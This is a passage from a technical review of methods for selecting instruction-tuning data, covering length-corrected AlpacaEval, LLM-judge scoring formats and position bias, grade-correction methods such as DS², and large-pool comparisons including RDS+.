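Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured AlpacaEval's bias toward longer answers and built a correction for it. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when they told the model to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

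Their correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts. For each instruction, the probability that the judge prefers the tested model is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + φ·tanh(d/s) + t)).

q is the difference in quality between the tested model and the baseline model, and t adjusts for how difficult the instruction is. d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of d. tanh levels off for large values, so an answer five times too long gets little more credit than one three times too long. The weight φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all 805 instructions. This average estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

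Suppose that q is −0.4, φ is 0.9 and t is zero, and that the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is 0.9 × 0.76, or 0.69, so the regression predicts a 57% chance of winning. Without the length term the chance falls to 40%, so the predicted preference for the longer answer is due to its length.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varies only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed instructions. The ranking of 38 models also agrees better with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous answers. The rank correlation rises from .94 to .98, although the improvement is not quite statistically significant (p = .07).

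Zhao and colleagues reported AlpacaEval scores without correcting for response length, and a correction could change their order. Their Llama-2-7B model scored 3.16%, against 2.74% for the model trained on the full Alpaca dataset, a lead of 0.42 points. Dubois and colleagues' length correction changes the scores of two other models by more than that. It raises the original Alpaca model, which writes short answers, from 2.6% to 5.9%, and lowers Guanaco-13B, whose answers are about as long as those of Zhao and colleagues' model, from 3.5% to 3.0%.

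*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction's regression needs both longer and shorter answers from a model to estimate the effect of length. If a model always writes more than the baseline, the regression has to extrapolate to predict how it would do at equal length. The correction also treats extra length as irrelevant, although some answers are longer because they contain more useful information. A developer filtering training data can use a fitted formula to remove a judge's preference for a feature such as length, but must first decide that the preference is a bias.

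### Later tests of the length rule

The rule became a standard baseline, and Fu and colleagues still used it in 2025, alongside selectors that combine model-generated grades with a check for diversity. Its results since then have been much less consistent.

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, tested selecting the longest responses on IFEval, which contains instructions that a program can check, such as mentioning a keyword at least three times. They trained Llama-2-13B on 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 examples from either Alpaca or Evol-Instruct. Selecting the longest responses gave the lowest score of six selectors in five of the six settings. With 1,000 Alpaca examples, it scored 19.4%, compared with 26.8% for the best selector and 36.2% for the full set. Selecting 3,000 Alpaca examples by instruction length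 gave 30.3%, the best result at that size. The comparison has no random baseline.

In the same study, Yang, Nie and colleagues suggest why the rule had worked earlier. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into separate features, and found that the number of features rose with text length (a correlation of .92). Longer responses may therefore contain more to learn from. But a set of long responses can repeat the same features, so the researchers select examples that add new ones.

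*ProDS* (2025) found that response length can matter very little. Its researchers selected 5% of Alpaca to match preferences on a test set where GPT-4 favored slightly shorter answers. When they replaced the selected examples with ones that had the longest possible responses, while keeping the same distribution of topics, the trained model's performance hardly changed.

*Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) gives a broader comparison. The pool was unusual because all 123,786 examples had received low grades from GPT-4o-mini. Each selector kept 54,888 of them. One selector, DS², corrects a judge's grades by comparing each example with its closest neighbors. If very similar examples have different grades, at least one grade is probably wrong. Another, DEITA, combines scores for quality and complexity with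 a check for diversity. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks that don't use an LLM judge to compare answers.

| Selector | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| Longest responses | 42.7 | 57.0 |
| LLM grades (a version of AlpaGasus) | 48.8 | 52.3 |
| Corrected grades and diversity (DS²) | 48.5 | 55.8 |
| DEITA | 44.8 | 55.8 |
| DEITA with corrected grades | 47.8 | 56.8 |

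Selecting by length gave the best results in this table for Llama and the worst for Mistral. Nearly all of its shortfall against random selection on Mistral comes from MMLU, where the model scored 25.4, about chance level. On the other four benchmarks, length and random selection were nearly equal, averaging 47.0 and 47.2. Correcting the grades improved DEITA on both models.

These differences are hard to interpret because Yang, Li and colleagues ran each selector only once. When they trained Mistral twice on their full dataset with different seeds, the two MMLU scores differed by about 15 points. The pool also puts LLM grades at a disadvantage because it contains only low-graded examples, so the grades vary little.

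In a better-controlled 2026 experiment by Gondara and colleagues, data selected by a judge beat the longest responses. Length also predicts training value better in some subjects than in others.

### Training settings can reverse the winner

Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, returned to the comparison between LIMA and the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses. They trained Llama-2-7B on each set under 16 combinations of settings, with two options each for the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. GPT-4o judged the models on three test sets. The longest responses clearly won under at least five combinations and LIMA under at least two, so a researcher who tried only one combination could have reported either result.

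Training settings often mattered more than the data. Two models trained on the same set of longest responses differed only in their settings, yet one beat the other 144 to 26, with 10 ties, on 180 test instructions. That margin is far wider than the 46.3% to 28.3% between the two datasets in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

Moon and colleagues list ten earlier studies, seven of which trained Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples for only three passes. In Moon and colleagues' own tests, 15 passes worked much better. They recommend searching for good settings for each dataset and comparing the best models, which multiplies the number of training runs each comparison needs. Under the best settings they found, the longest responses were arguably better training data than LIMA, as Zhao and colleagues had reported. They did not include AlpaGasus's graded examples, so the comparison between length and an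 LLM judge has not been checked in the same way.

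## One judge, five scoring scales, 66 trained models

Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the Alpaca data from 0 to 5, but they could have asked for a yes or no, a percentage, or a comparison of two responses. Gondara and colleagues tested whether the choice of format matters. They had three LLM judges score the same responses in five formats, then trained models on the responses that one judge scored highest.

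### Ties and the effective number of levels

Gondara and colleagues drew their pool of 4,000 prompts and 15,406 responses from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with responses from several language models and GPT-4's grades for each response. The judges were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. In the first three formats, a judge accepted or rejected a single response, rated it from 1 to 5, or scored it from 0 to 100. In the anchored format, the judge compared each response with one fixed response to the same prompt. In the tournament, it compared every pair of responses to a prompt, and each response's score was its average win rate.

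The table gives DeepSeek's results. The last column shows how often its top-scored response was also GPT-4's favorite, which would happen 36% of the time by chance.

| Format | Chance that two responses tie | Effective levels | Prompts with a tied top score | Top choice matches GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | .501 | 2.0 | 78% | 51% |
| 1 to 5 | .240 | 4.2 | 60% | 58% |
| 0 to 100 | .143 | 7.0 | 45% | 61% |
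| Anchored | .365 | 2.7 | 23% | 53% |
| Tournament | .072 | 13.8 | 5% | 54% |

The effective number of levels is 1 divided by the probability that two randomly drawn responses tie. That probability is p₁² + p₂² + …, where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of responses that receive each score. A judge that uses five scores equally often has a tie probability of .2 and therefore five effective levels. If a judge gives half the pool an 85, a quarter a 75 and a quarter a 45, the tie probability is .375, so the judge has only about 2.7 effective levels even though it uses three scores.

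On the 0-to-100 scale, DeepSeek used only 37 different scores, and four of them (85, 75, 45 and 65) covered 70% of the responses. Across the three judges, this scale effectively had 7 to 12 levels, depending on the judge and on whether the researchers used this measure or a similar one based on entropy. The 1-to-5 scale effectively had 3.3 to 4.4. Offering twenty times as many scores therefore gave only two to three times the resolution.

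Ties matter because the filter has to break them at random. With a yes-or-no verdict, the top score was tied in 77 to 78% of prompts for all three judges. A judge that accepted each of four responses at random, with probability one half, would produce a similar figure, because it would accept exactly one response in 25% of prompts and the top score would be tied in the other 75%.

The format accounted for 97% of the variation in tie probability and the judge for 0.4%. This is partly because a two-level scale cannot have a tie probability below .5. The choice of judge mattered more for agreement with GPT-4, mainly because Nemotron agreed less than the other two. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared ten models and found that the choice of model caused more variation in verdicts than the prompt or the scale did. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage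 points. These results are compatible because a strict judge and a lenient one can produce the same number of ties.

### Why Kendall's tau-b misleads

A developer might choose a format by checking how well its ranking agrees with a trusted one. Kendall's tau measures this agreement by comparing how the two rankings order each pair of items. The simplest version, τa, subtracts the number of pairs in the wrong order from the number in the right order and divides by the total number of pairs, n. Another version, τb, divides by √((n − t₁)(n − t₂)) instead, where t₁ and t₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings.

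Suppose the trusted ranking puts response a above b and b above c, and a yes-or-no judge accepts a and b but rejects c. The judge orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties the third, so τa is 2/3, or .67. τb divides by √(2 × 3), or 2.45, instead of 3, which raises the result to .82. But a filter that keeps one response will pick a only half the time, and τb does not penalize that.

τb and τa ranked the scoring formats in opposite orders. For DeepSeek, τb was .55 for yes or no, .53 for 1 to 5 and .52 for 0 to 100, while τa was .22, .34 and .38. A developer who relied on τb would have chosen yes or no, the format that most often leaves the selection to chance. Gondara and colleagues recommend using τa or counting how often the top choice is right.

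### Position bias

When a judge compares two responses, its verdict can depend on which one it reads first. Swapping them separates this bias from a real preference. Verdicts range from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"). If q is the judge's preference for the candidate and b is its preference for whatever is in position A, the verdict is q + b when the candidate is in position A and −q + b after the swap. Half the sum of the two verdicts is therefore b, and half the difference is q.

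For example, a judge that returns +1 both times has b = 1 and q = 0, so it prefers whichever response comes first. If it returns +1 and then −1, b = 0 and q = 1.

Gondara and colleagues did this for 500 candidates per judge. DeepSeek and Qwen both had an average b of −0.33, a mild preference for the second response. Nemotron's average was +0.89, a strong preference for the first. When the two responses were identical, Nemotron rated them a tie only 42% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the others.

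The tournament had the fewest ties, but this bias made its fine-grained scores less useful because they partly reflected the order in which the responses were listed. Each pair met only once, always with the earlier-listed response in position A. Among prompts with four responses, DeepSeek's winner was the last one listed 45% of the time, and Nemotron's was the first one listed 68% of the time. Without position bias, both figures would be about 25%.

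Judging every pair in both orders and averaging removes b but doubles the number of judgments. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, looked for a check that takes less computation. They tested four small judges on 534 pairs and found that swapping the responses reversed a judge's preference in 31 to 50% of them. The judges' first verdict was right 60 to 69% of the time on pairs with a stable verdict, but only about half the time on the others. A linear formula applied to a judge's internal activity during the first reading could partly predict which pairs would flip. Given one pair that flips and one that doesn't, it rated the first as more likely to flip 62 to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. A developer could re-judge only the risky pairs, though Shaik and colleagues did not test how much computation this would save.

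### What the selected data did in training

For training, Gondara and colleagues used only DeepSeek's scores. They kept the top-scored response to each prompt, then the best 10, 25 or 50% of those. They also built random sets and sets of the longest responses in the same way. They used LoRA to train three copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on each set and three more on the full pool, for a total of 66 models.

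Each model answered 300 new prompts, and four judges compared its answers with the responses GPT-4 had graded highest. The table shows results at 50% retention, or 2,000 examples, in percentage points of win rate. Values in parentheses were not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

| Comparison | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.20 | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
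| 1 to 5 over random | 9.9 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 5.4 |
| Anchored over random | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| 0 to 100 over random | 8.0 | 8.8 | 9.1 | 3.8 |
| Tournament over random | 6.4 | (5.3) | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Yes or no over random | 4.8 | 8.6 | 8.2 | (2.6) |
| 1 to 5 over longest | 6.2 | 7.9 | 7.8 | (1.3) |

Three formats beat random selection under all four judges. At 25% retention, the 1-to-5 and 0-to-100 scales beat it under three. At 10%, no format beat it under more than two judges. Adjusting for the length and formatting of the answers changed these differences by less than 2 points.

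Only the 1-to-5 scale beat the longest responses under three judges. The comparison was unfair to the longest responses because training cut off every example at 1,024 tokens, which removed the ends of 11 to 25% of them but of no more than about 6% of the examples in the other sets. Fu and colleagues got the opposite result when they selected 5% of a version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4. Training on the longest responses gave an average benchmark score of 46.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and 56.9 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 45.5 and 55.9 for DS², which uses corrected LLM grades.

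A weak judge may be no better than a simple length rule. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) found that Qwen2.5 judges with fewer than 7 billion parameters agreed with people no better than a rule that always picks the longer answer.

The formats selected largely different examples. At 10% retention, two formats shared an average of about 16 of their 400 examples, compared with about 10 for two random selections. At 50%, they shared about a quarter of their examples, about twice as many as expected by chance. But no format produced better models than another under more than one judge.

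Gondara and colleagues suggest that many different selections from this pool are good enough. In support of this, models trained on 400 random examples came within 2 points of models trained on all 15,406. In such a pool, the choice of format can make little difference.

Small differences between formats may still exist, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 3 to 5 points. The yes-or-no models scored below the 1-to-5 models in all 12 combinations of judge and retention rate, but all four judges graded the same models, so this is weaker evidence than 12 independent comparisons would be. For a new pool, a 1-to-5 or 0-to-100 scale is a sensible default because it takes no more compute than a yes or no and depends less on chance.

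### How model judges and human judges are unreliable

Linear models of human judges seem to have helped mainly by removing inconsistency, so the potential gain from a linear model of an LLM judge depends on how inconsistent that judge is.

If the judge always outputs its most probable next word, repeating a question should give the same answer. Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 comparisons this way and no verdict changed, but swapping the order of the responses changed 19 to 47 verdicts. Developers can also let the model choose its words with some randomness. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that repeating a judgment at a common randomness setting changed 13.6% of outcomes on average, and that combining several trials reduced the problem. People are probably less consistent than LLM judges. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that LLM judges were more consistent with themselves than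 human experts were, and far more consistent than crowd workers.

A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of two small judges correlated .53 with each other but only .28 and .34 with human ratings. The judges apparently shared preferences that people do not have, and averaging their scores would not remove those preferences.

LLM judges can also differ greatly in strictness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared them with pairs of trained people who had graded the same essays. The people in each pair differed in average strictness by at most 1% of the score range, while the LLM judges spread over 15 to 33%. These differences don't affect a ranking by a single judge, but if a developer splits a pool between two judges and applies one cut-off, most of the training data will come from the lenient judge's half.

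People and models also have trouble with different cases. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied 1,600 news summaries rated by eight people and 17 LLM judges. They fitted a statistical model to each group's ratings, accounting for summary quality and rater strictness, and measured how far the actual ratings fell from the predicted ones. By this measure, 75% of the LLM ratings of factual consistency were hard cases, compared with 51% of the human ones. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. A developer with a small budget for human review might therefore spend it on checking facts.

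One set of verdicts is not enough to measure a judge's reliability. A developer also needs either the correct verdicts or the judge's verdicts under several wordings of the prompt. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of ten points, and it was wrong on 4.7% of the points. A standard reliability coefficient was .522 for its verdicts and .523 for perfect verdicts, because the coefficient depends mostly on how much the answers themselves vary.

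### Correcting the grades

The simplest correction is a regression of human scores on the judge's scores:

human score = α + β × judge's score + error.

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) fits this model separately for each judge and rubric. α corrects for general strictness or leniency, and β corrects for scores that are spread too far apart or too close together. According to *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), such rescaling is unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated examples.

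Rescaling is useful for a fixed cut-off or for putting several judges on one scale. But if β is positive, rescaling doesn't change the ranking, so a filter that keeps one judge's top 10% will keep the same examples. Quantile matching, the method in *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), also preserves the ranking, except that it may create or break ties. A correction can change the ranking only if it uses information besides the grade, such as the response length in Dubois and colleagues' regression.

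DS² gets this information from similar examples. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, assume that an example and its two nearest neighbors in meaning deserve the same grade. From how often neighbors' grades disagree, they estimate a table T, in which Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example deserving grade i receives grade j. They also estimate pᵢ, the share of examples that deserve grade i. If Nᵢ examples received grade i and these make up a share sᵢ of the pool, the expected number of wrong grades among them is

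Nᵢ × (1 − Tᵢᵢpᵢ / sᵢ).

Suppose 1,600 of 10,000 examples received a 5, but only 10% of the pool deserves one, and the judge gives a deserving example a 5 with probability .8. Then the fraction of 5s that are correct is .8 × .10 / .16 = .5, so about 800 are wrong. DS² marks the 800 that agree least with their neighbors as candidates for changing to the grade the neighbors support. Another rule limits the changes, because otherwise too many good examples would move toward the most common grade, usually 3.

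Pang and colleagues used grades from three different models to select 10,000 of 300,000 examples, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on them. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks. Random selection scored 57.4.

| Model that gave the grades | Highest grades only | Grades and diversity | Corrected grades and diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.1 | 60.2 | 61.4 |
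| Mistral-7B | 58.7 | 60.7 | 61.1 |

The correction added 0.4 to 1.2 points, and adding diversity contributed more, 1.1 to 2.1 points. Pang and colleagues mention repeated trials only for random selection, so the smaller gains could be noise. They do all go in the same direction, however.

The method's main assumption is risky for safety data. Two responses about a chirping smoke alarm may be nearly identical except that only one recommends a new battery. If most of the dangerous response's neighbors have good grades, DS² could treat its correct low grade as an error and raise it. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in wording can change whether a response is correct, but expect such cases to average out over the pool. That may be true for the estimate of T, but DS² could still replace a correct grade on an individual example with a wrong one.

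Fu and colleagues instead compare each example with slightly altered copies of itself. Their score, computed with GPT-2, measures how much the instruction helps a model predict the response. The score can be fragile, and in one example it dropped sharply when "average" was changed to "mean" in the instruction. So they add small random changes to the numbers that represent the text, recompute the score 30 times, and prefer examples whose scores have a high average and a low variance. This check alone raised the average score across six benchmarks from 60.0 to 60.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 70.5 to 70.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. A developer could test a judge's grades the same way by rewording each example, but would pay for every extra grading.

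### Replacing the judge with a linear model

A linear model of an LLM judge can take the judge's own answers to narrower questions as inputs. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) regresses a judge's overall verdict on its scores for separate criteria, once as a weighted sum and once with squares and products of the scores added. The better fit explained 74% of the variance in verdicts for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, so DeepSeek-R1-32B's overall verdicts had little to do with its own scores on the stated criteria. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) summarizes a judge's decisions as explicit rules instead of weights.

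Whether the formula should replace the judge depends on the part of the judge's grades that the formula does not explain. Suppose the grades have a validity of .30 and the formula explains 74% of their variance. If the other 26% is pure noise, the formula's validity is .30/√.74, or .35. If the remainder has predictive value, the formula loses it, and the judge is the better selector once the remainder's validity is more than about 27% of the formula's. For human judges, the remainder usually had almost no validity. For LLM judges, these studies did not test how well the remainder predicts the performance of models trained on the selected data.

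Fitting a formula to human labels instead of the judge's verdicts has had some success. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained a small linear classifier on the internal activity of 50 judges to predict which of two answers people preferred. On LLMBar, a test where the more polished answer is usually the worse one, the classifier agreed with people 85% of the time, compared with 46% for the judges' verdicts averaged over both answer orders. Some of the classifier's accuracy came from learning that shorter answers tend to win on this test, a rule that is right 80% of the time alone. After removing the influence of length and other surface features, the classifier still reached 69%. It beat the order-averaged verdicts on seven of eight benchmarks, though by only 0.3 points on one of them. On the eighth, where length was least predictive of people's preferences, the classifier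 reached 55.5% agreement and the verdicts 58.2%.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained small models on preference pairs labeled by the judge, by a simpler version of the classifier, or by people. On LLMBar, a model trained on the judge's labels chose the right answer 46% of the time, compared with 79% for the classifier's labels and 83% for human labels. The test had only 80 items. On RewardBench 2, models trained on the judge's and the classifier's labels differed by at most 2.5 points.

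This does not show that the old bootstrapping result carries over, because bootstrapping uses only the judge's verdicts, while the classifier needs human labels. A direct test would fit a formula to an LLM judge's grades, select data from one pool with both the judge and the formula, and train models on each selection. None of these studies ran this test. The formula might help even if the judge is perfectly consistent, because it would break ties. An equal-weight sum of five 1-to-5 grades has 21 possible values, while a single grade has five.

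## Large pools in which scoring does no better than chance

In the UltraFeedback experiment, an LLM judge choosing from about 15,000 responses picked better training data than a random draw did. Developers of general-purpose assistants often choose from hundreds of thousands or millions of examples collected from many sources. Researchers found that most selectors they tested on pools of that size did no better than a random draw, and several did worse.

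### Six selectors and five random draws

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, used two large pools. OpenHermes 2.5 has about a million examples from 16 sources, and WildChat supplied 440,000 English conversations between real users and ChatGPT. From each pool, they selected 10,000 examples with six published methods and drew five random samples of the same size.

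Four of the methods score each example separately. Cross-entropy picks the responses with the highest total loss, which tend to be long. IFD (instruction-following difficulty) divides a model's loss on a response given the instruction by its loss on the response alone, so a high value means the instruction helped little. LESS compares how an example would change the model's parameters with how a set of reference examples would change them. SelectIT has a model rate each example from 1 to 5, which makes it a kind of LLM judge. The other two methods, DiverseEvol and ZIP, select for variety across the whole set. DiverseEvol keeps adding examples unlike those already in the set, and ZIP adds examples that make the set hard to compress, because a set with little repetition compresses poorly.

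The table gives each trained model's average over six benchmark scores. The last row is a seventh selector, described below.

| Selector | Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | Qwen2-7B, WildChat | Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, worst to best of five | 57.0–59.3 | 58.5–59.6 | 51.6–54.0 | 52.8–54.4 |
| Random, average | 58.1 | 59.2 | 53.0 | 53.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 60.4 | 47.6 | 54.1 |
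| IFD | 55.1 | 57.4 | 48.7 | 53.1 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 53.8 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 58.7 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 59.7 | 53.5 | 52.1 |
| ZIP | 58.8 | 60.5 | 52.9 | 54.6 |
| Longest within clusters | 58.2 | 58.6 | 56.2 | 55.5 |

The six methods produced 24 results, of which 5 beat the best of five random draws and 10 fell below the worst. Chance alone would put about 4 results above the best draw, because a sixth random draw would beat the other five about one time in six. ZIP came closest to a reliable gain, but it led the random average by more than a point only on WildChat.

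Xia and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random selection. Their test compared raw scores from benchmarks whose typical results differ by 30 points or more, so it could hardly have detected a gain of one or two points. The spread of the five random draws is better evidence of whether a method beats chance.

SelectIT fell below the random average in all four columns. However, its ratings came from small models, and the researchers left out graders such as GPT-4 because grading so many examples with them would be expensive. LESS was also at a disadvantage, because it needs reference examples from a target task and was given a random thousand from the pool instead.

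Selecting by length beat the random average for Llama 3 but not for Qwen2. Xia and colleagues sorted each pool into clusters of similar examples and picked by length within each cluster, taking a number proportional to the cluster's size. Llama 3 scored about three points above the random average on OpenHermes and two on WildChat. With 50,000 examples, selecting by length still beat every random draw from WildChat on Llama 3, but the best random draw from OpenHermes scored slightly higher (55.6 against 55.4). Xia and colleagues suggest that weaker base models gain most from long texts, but two models are too few to establish that.

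### Rankings that change with the pool, the budget and the test

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) independently tested an LLM judge. They had GPT-3.5 grade examples as in AlpaGasus, and compared its selections with the longest responses, the selections made by IFD and DEITA, and three random draws. They used four pools of 15,000 to 196,000 examples, kept between 1,000 and 10,000, and trained LLaMA-7B on each selection.

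On AlpacaEval with length correction, only DEITA, which includes a diversity check, beat random selection in every pool and at every budget. The other rankings were unstable. On Dolly, IFD was the best selector with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a developer who relied on a trial at the smaller size would have chosen the worst method for the larger one.

The choice of test mattered as much. Random selection came last on MMLU in every pool but was competitive on an average of several similar benchmarks. AlpacaEval and IFEval are both meant to measure how well a model follows instructions, yet the selectors' results on the two were at best weakly correlated, and the correlation was close to negative at the largest budget. On LLMBar, training on the full pool beat training on any selected subset, including random ones.

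Selection was also expensive compared with training. Computing IFD for all of Alpaca cost about $111 in rented hardware, DEITA cost $34, and the GPT-3.5 grades cost $13, while training on the whole dataset cost $16. Training on a fifth of Alpaca would cost about $3, so a developer who paid for the GPT-3.5 grades and then trained on the selected fifth would have saved nothing.

### A predicted gain that did not appear

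Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tested an indicator formula with hand-set weights. They were training models to reason in Greek and wanted reasoning traces (the working that a model writes before its answer) that showed real problem-solving. Their formula was

score = 0.40b + 0.25v + 0.25p + 0.10ℓ,

where b marks backtracking, v marks checking, p is the share of the trace in flowing prose, and ℓ depends on length. Backtracking got the largest weight because a tidy write-up of a finished solution never contains it.

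Researchers kept the 15,607 highest-scoring traces out of 62,562 and predicted in advance that training on them would beat training on a random set of the same size by more than two points. The selected traces gave an accuracy of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the random set and 69.5 for all 62,562.

The paper's section heading, "Data selection does nothing", is too strong. Three training runs of one configuration, differing only in random seed, scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. By the paper's sample-size formula, detecting a true gain of two points against that much noise would take about 100 training runs per condition. The experiment therefore doesn't support the scoring formula, but it doesn't rule out the predicted gain either.

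### RDS+: choosing examples that resemble the task

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, found a selector that did beat random selection on a very large pool. They gathered 5.8 million examples from the sources of Tülu 2, an open instruction dataset, before its developers had cut them down. The winning method, RDS+, asks how similar an example is to the tasks the developer cares about, and ignores how good it is. It works as follows:

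1. The developer collects a few sample questions with answers from each target task. In this study there were between 8 and 500 per task.
2. A language model reads every sample and every example in the pool. For each token, its last layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the text up to that point.
3. RDS+ averages these vectors into one per text. In a text of L tokens, token i gets the weight i / (1 + 2 + … + L), so a four-token text has weights of .1, .2, .3 and .4. Later tokens count more because their vectors reflect more of the text.
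4. For each pair of a sample and a pool example, RDS+ computes the cosine similarity, which is high when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.
5. For a single task, the samples take turns. Each one claims the most similar example still available, until the budget runs out. For several tasks, an example's score on a task is its highest similarity to any of that task's samples, and the tasks take turns claiming examples.

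When Ivison and colleagues averaged the similarities over tasks instead of having the tasks take turns, the result fell from 50.9 to 47.9, probably because math examples had higher similarities than chat examples and displaced them.

The next table shows some results for Llama 2 7B after training on 326,000 examples. SQuAD tests reading comprehension. A balanced random draw takes equal numbers of examples from each source, as far as the supply allows. GTR and NV-Embed are ready-made models that turn texts into vectors, used here in place of the language model in step 2.

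| Selector | Average of seven tests | GSM8K | SQuAD | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDS+ | 50.9 | 35.2 | 89.0 | 45.6 |
| Tülu 2, mixed by its developers | 49.5 | 22.7 | 86.9 | 54.4 |
| Similarity, GTR | 48.0 | 32.8 | 88.4 | 35.7 |
| Random, balanced | 47.5 | 21.8 | 87.9 | 43.2 |
| Similarity, NV-Embed | 45.3 | 28.7 | 89.1 | 17.9 |
| Random | 44.5 | 18.0 | 81.5 | 33.9 |
| Middle perplexity | 41.3 | 13.3 | 86.2 | 20.7 |
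| Highest perplexity | 36.6 | 10.5 | 80.3 | 5.6 |
| IFD | 35.7 | 21.8 | 17.0 | 57.4 |

Balanced random selection beat every automatic method except RDS+ and GTR. The perplexity scores and IFD did much worse than even plain random selection. The study did not include an LLM judge.

A larger pool should help a good selector because it contains more excellent examples. Ivison and colleagues tested this by selecting 10,000 examples per task, first from 200,000 and then from all 5.8 million. RDS+ improved from 46.4 to 50.5, while IFD fell from 38.7 to 35.8 and highest perplexity from 34.2 to 30.4. The retention rate had dropped from 5% to under 0.2%, so the examples selected by IFD and perplexity had more extreme scores and were apparently odd instead of good.

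RDS+ takes a lot of compute because a model has to read the entire pool. Ivison and colleagues estimate that this reading takes as much compute as training on a third of the pool, or 1.9 million examples. To select 10,000 examples, a developer would use nearly 200 times as much compute on selection as on training. For 326,000 examples the ratio is about six, and the total compute would be enough to train on about 2.3 million random examples instead. The researchers found that RDS+ began to be worth its compute at roughly this point. Training on the whole pool gave about the same average score as training on those 326,000 examples. A smaller model can do the reading with little loss, which would lower the threshold at which RDS+ becomes worthwhile.

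RDS+ also used information that the other scores and the random draws lacked, since its samples came from the same benchmarks as the final tests. With samples from WildChat instead, its average was 47.8, about level with balanced random selection. Samples from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat requests, gave 50.4. On the newer Tülu 3 pool, however, Arena-Hard samples gave an average of 67.3, well below the 74.7 for balanced random selection. The resulting model had the highest AlpacaEval score in the comparison, but its scores on reading and multilingual questions fell sharply.

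*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* retested RDS+ with budgets of 500 to 10,000 examples. RDS+ stayed ahead of random selection on GSM8K, but on several other tasks random selection matched or beat many of the targeted methods as the budget grew. To show mathematically why this might be expected, the paper derives an upper limit on how much the best-matched set can gain over a random one. The limit's main budget-dependent term shrinks in proportion to B^(−1/d), where B is the budget and d is the number of dimensions in the vectors. This explains little of the result, because with the 8,192 dimensions in the paper's own illustration, going from 500 to 10,000 examples shrinks that term by only 0.04%. A simpler explanation is that close matches run out as the budget grows.

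### How a score can discard a whole kind of data

Suppose a pool has 50,000 factual questions, 30,000 writing requests and 20,000 refusals of harmful requests. A selector scores each example. Within each kind, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for questions, −1 for writing requests and −2 for refusals. The developer keeps the 10,000 examples with the highest scores.

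| | Questions | Writing | Refusals | Divergence from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0 |
| A typical random draw | 50.4% | 29.8% | 19.8% | .00001 |
| Highest scores | 91.1% | 8.5% | 0.4% | .12 |

Only about 40 of the 20,000 refusals survive. A random draw would keep about 2,000.

The last column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two sets of proportions differ. Call the pool's shares P and the selected set's shares Q, and let M be the average of the two for each kind. Then

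JSD = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M),

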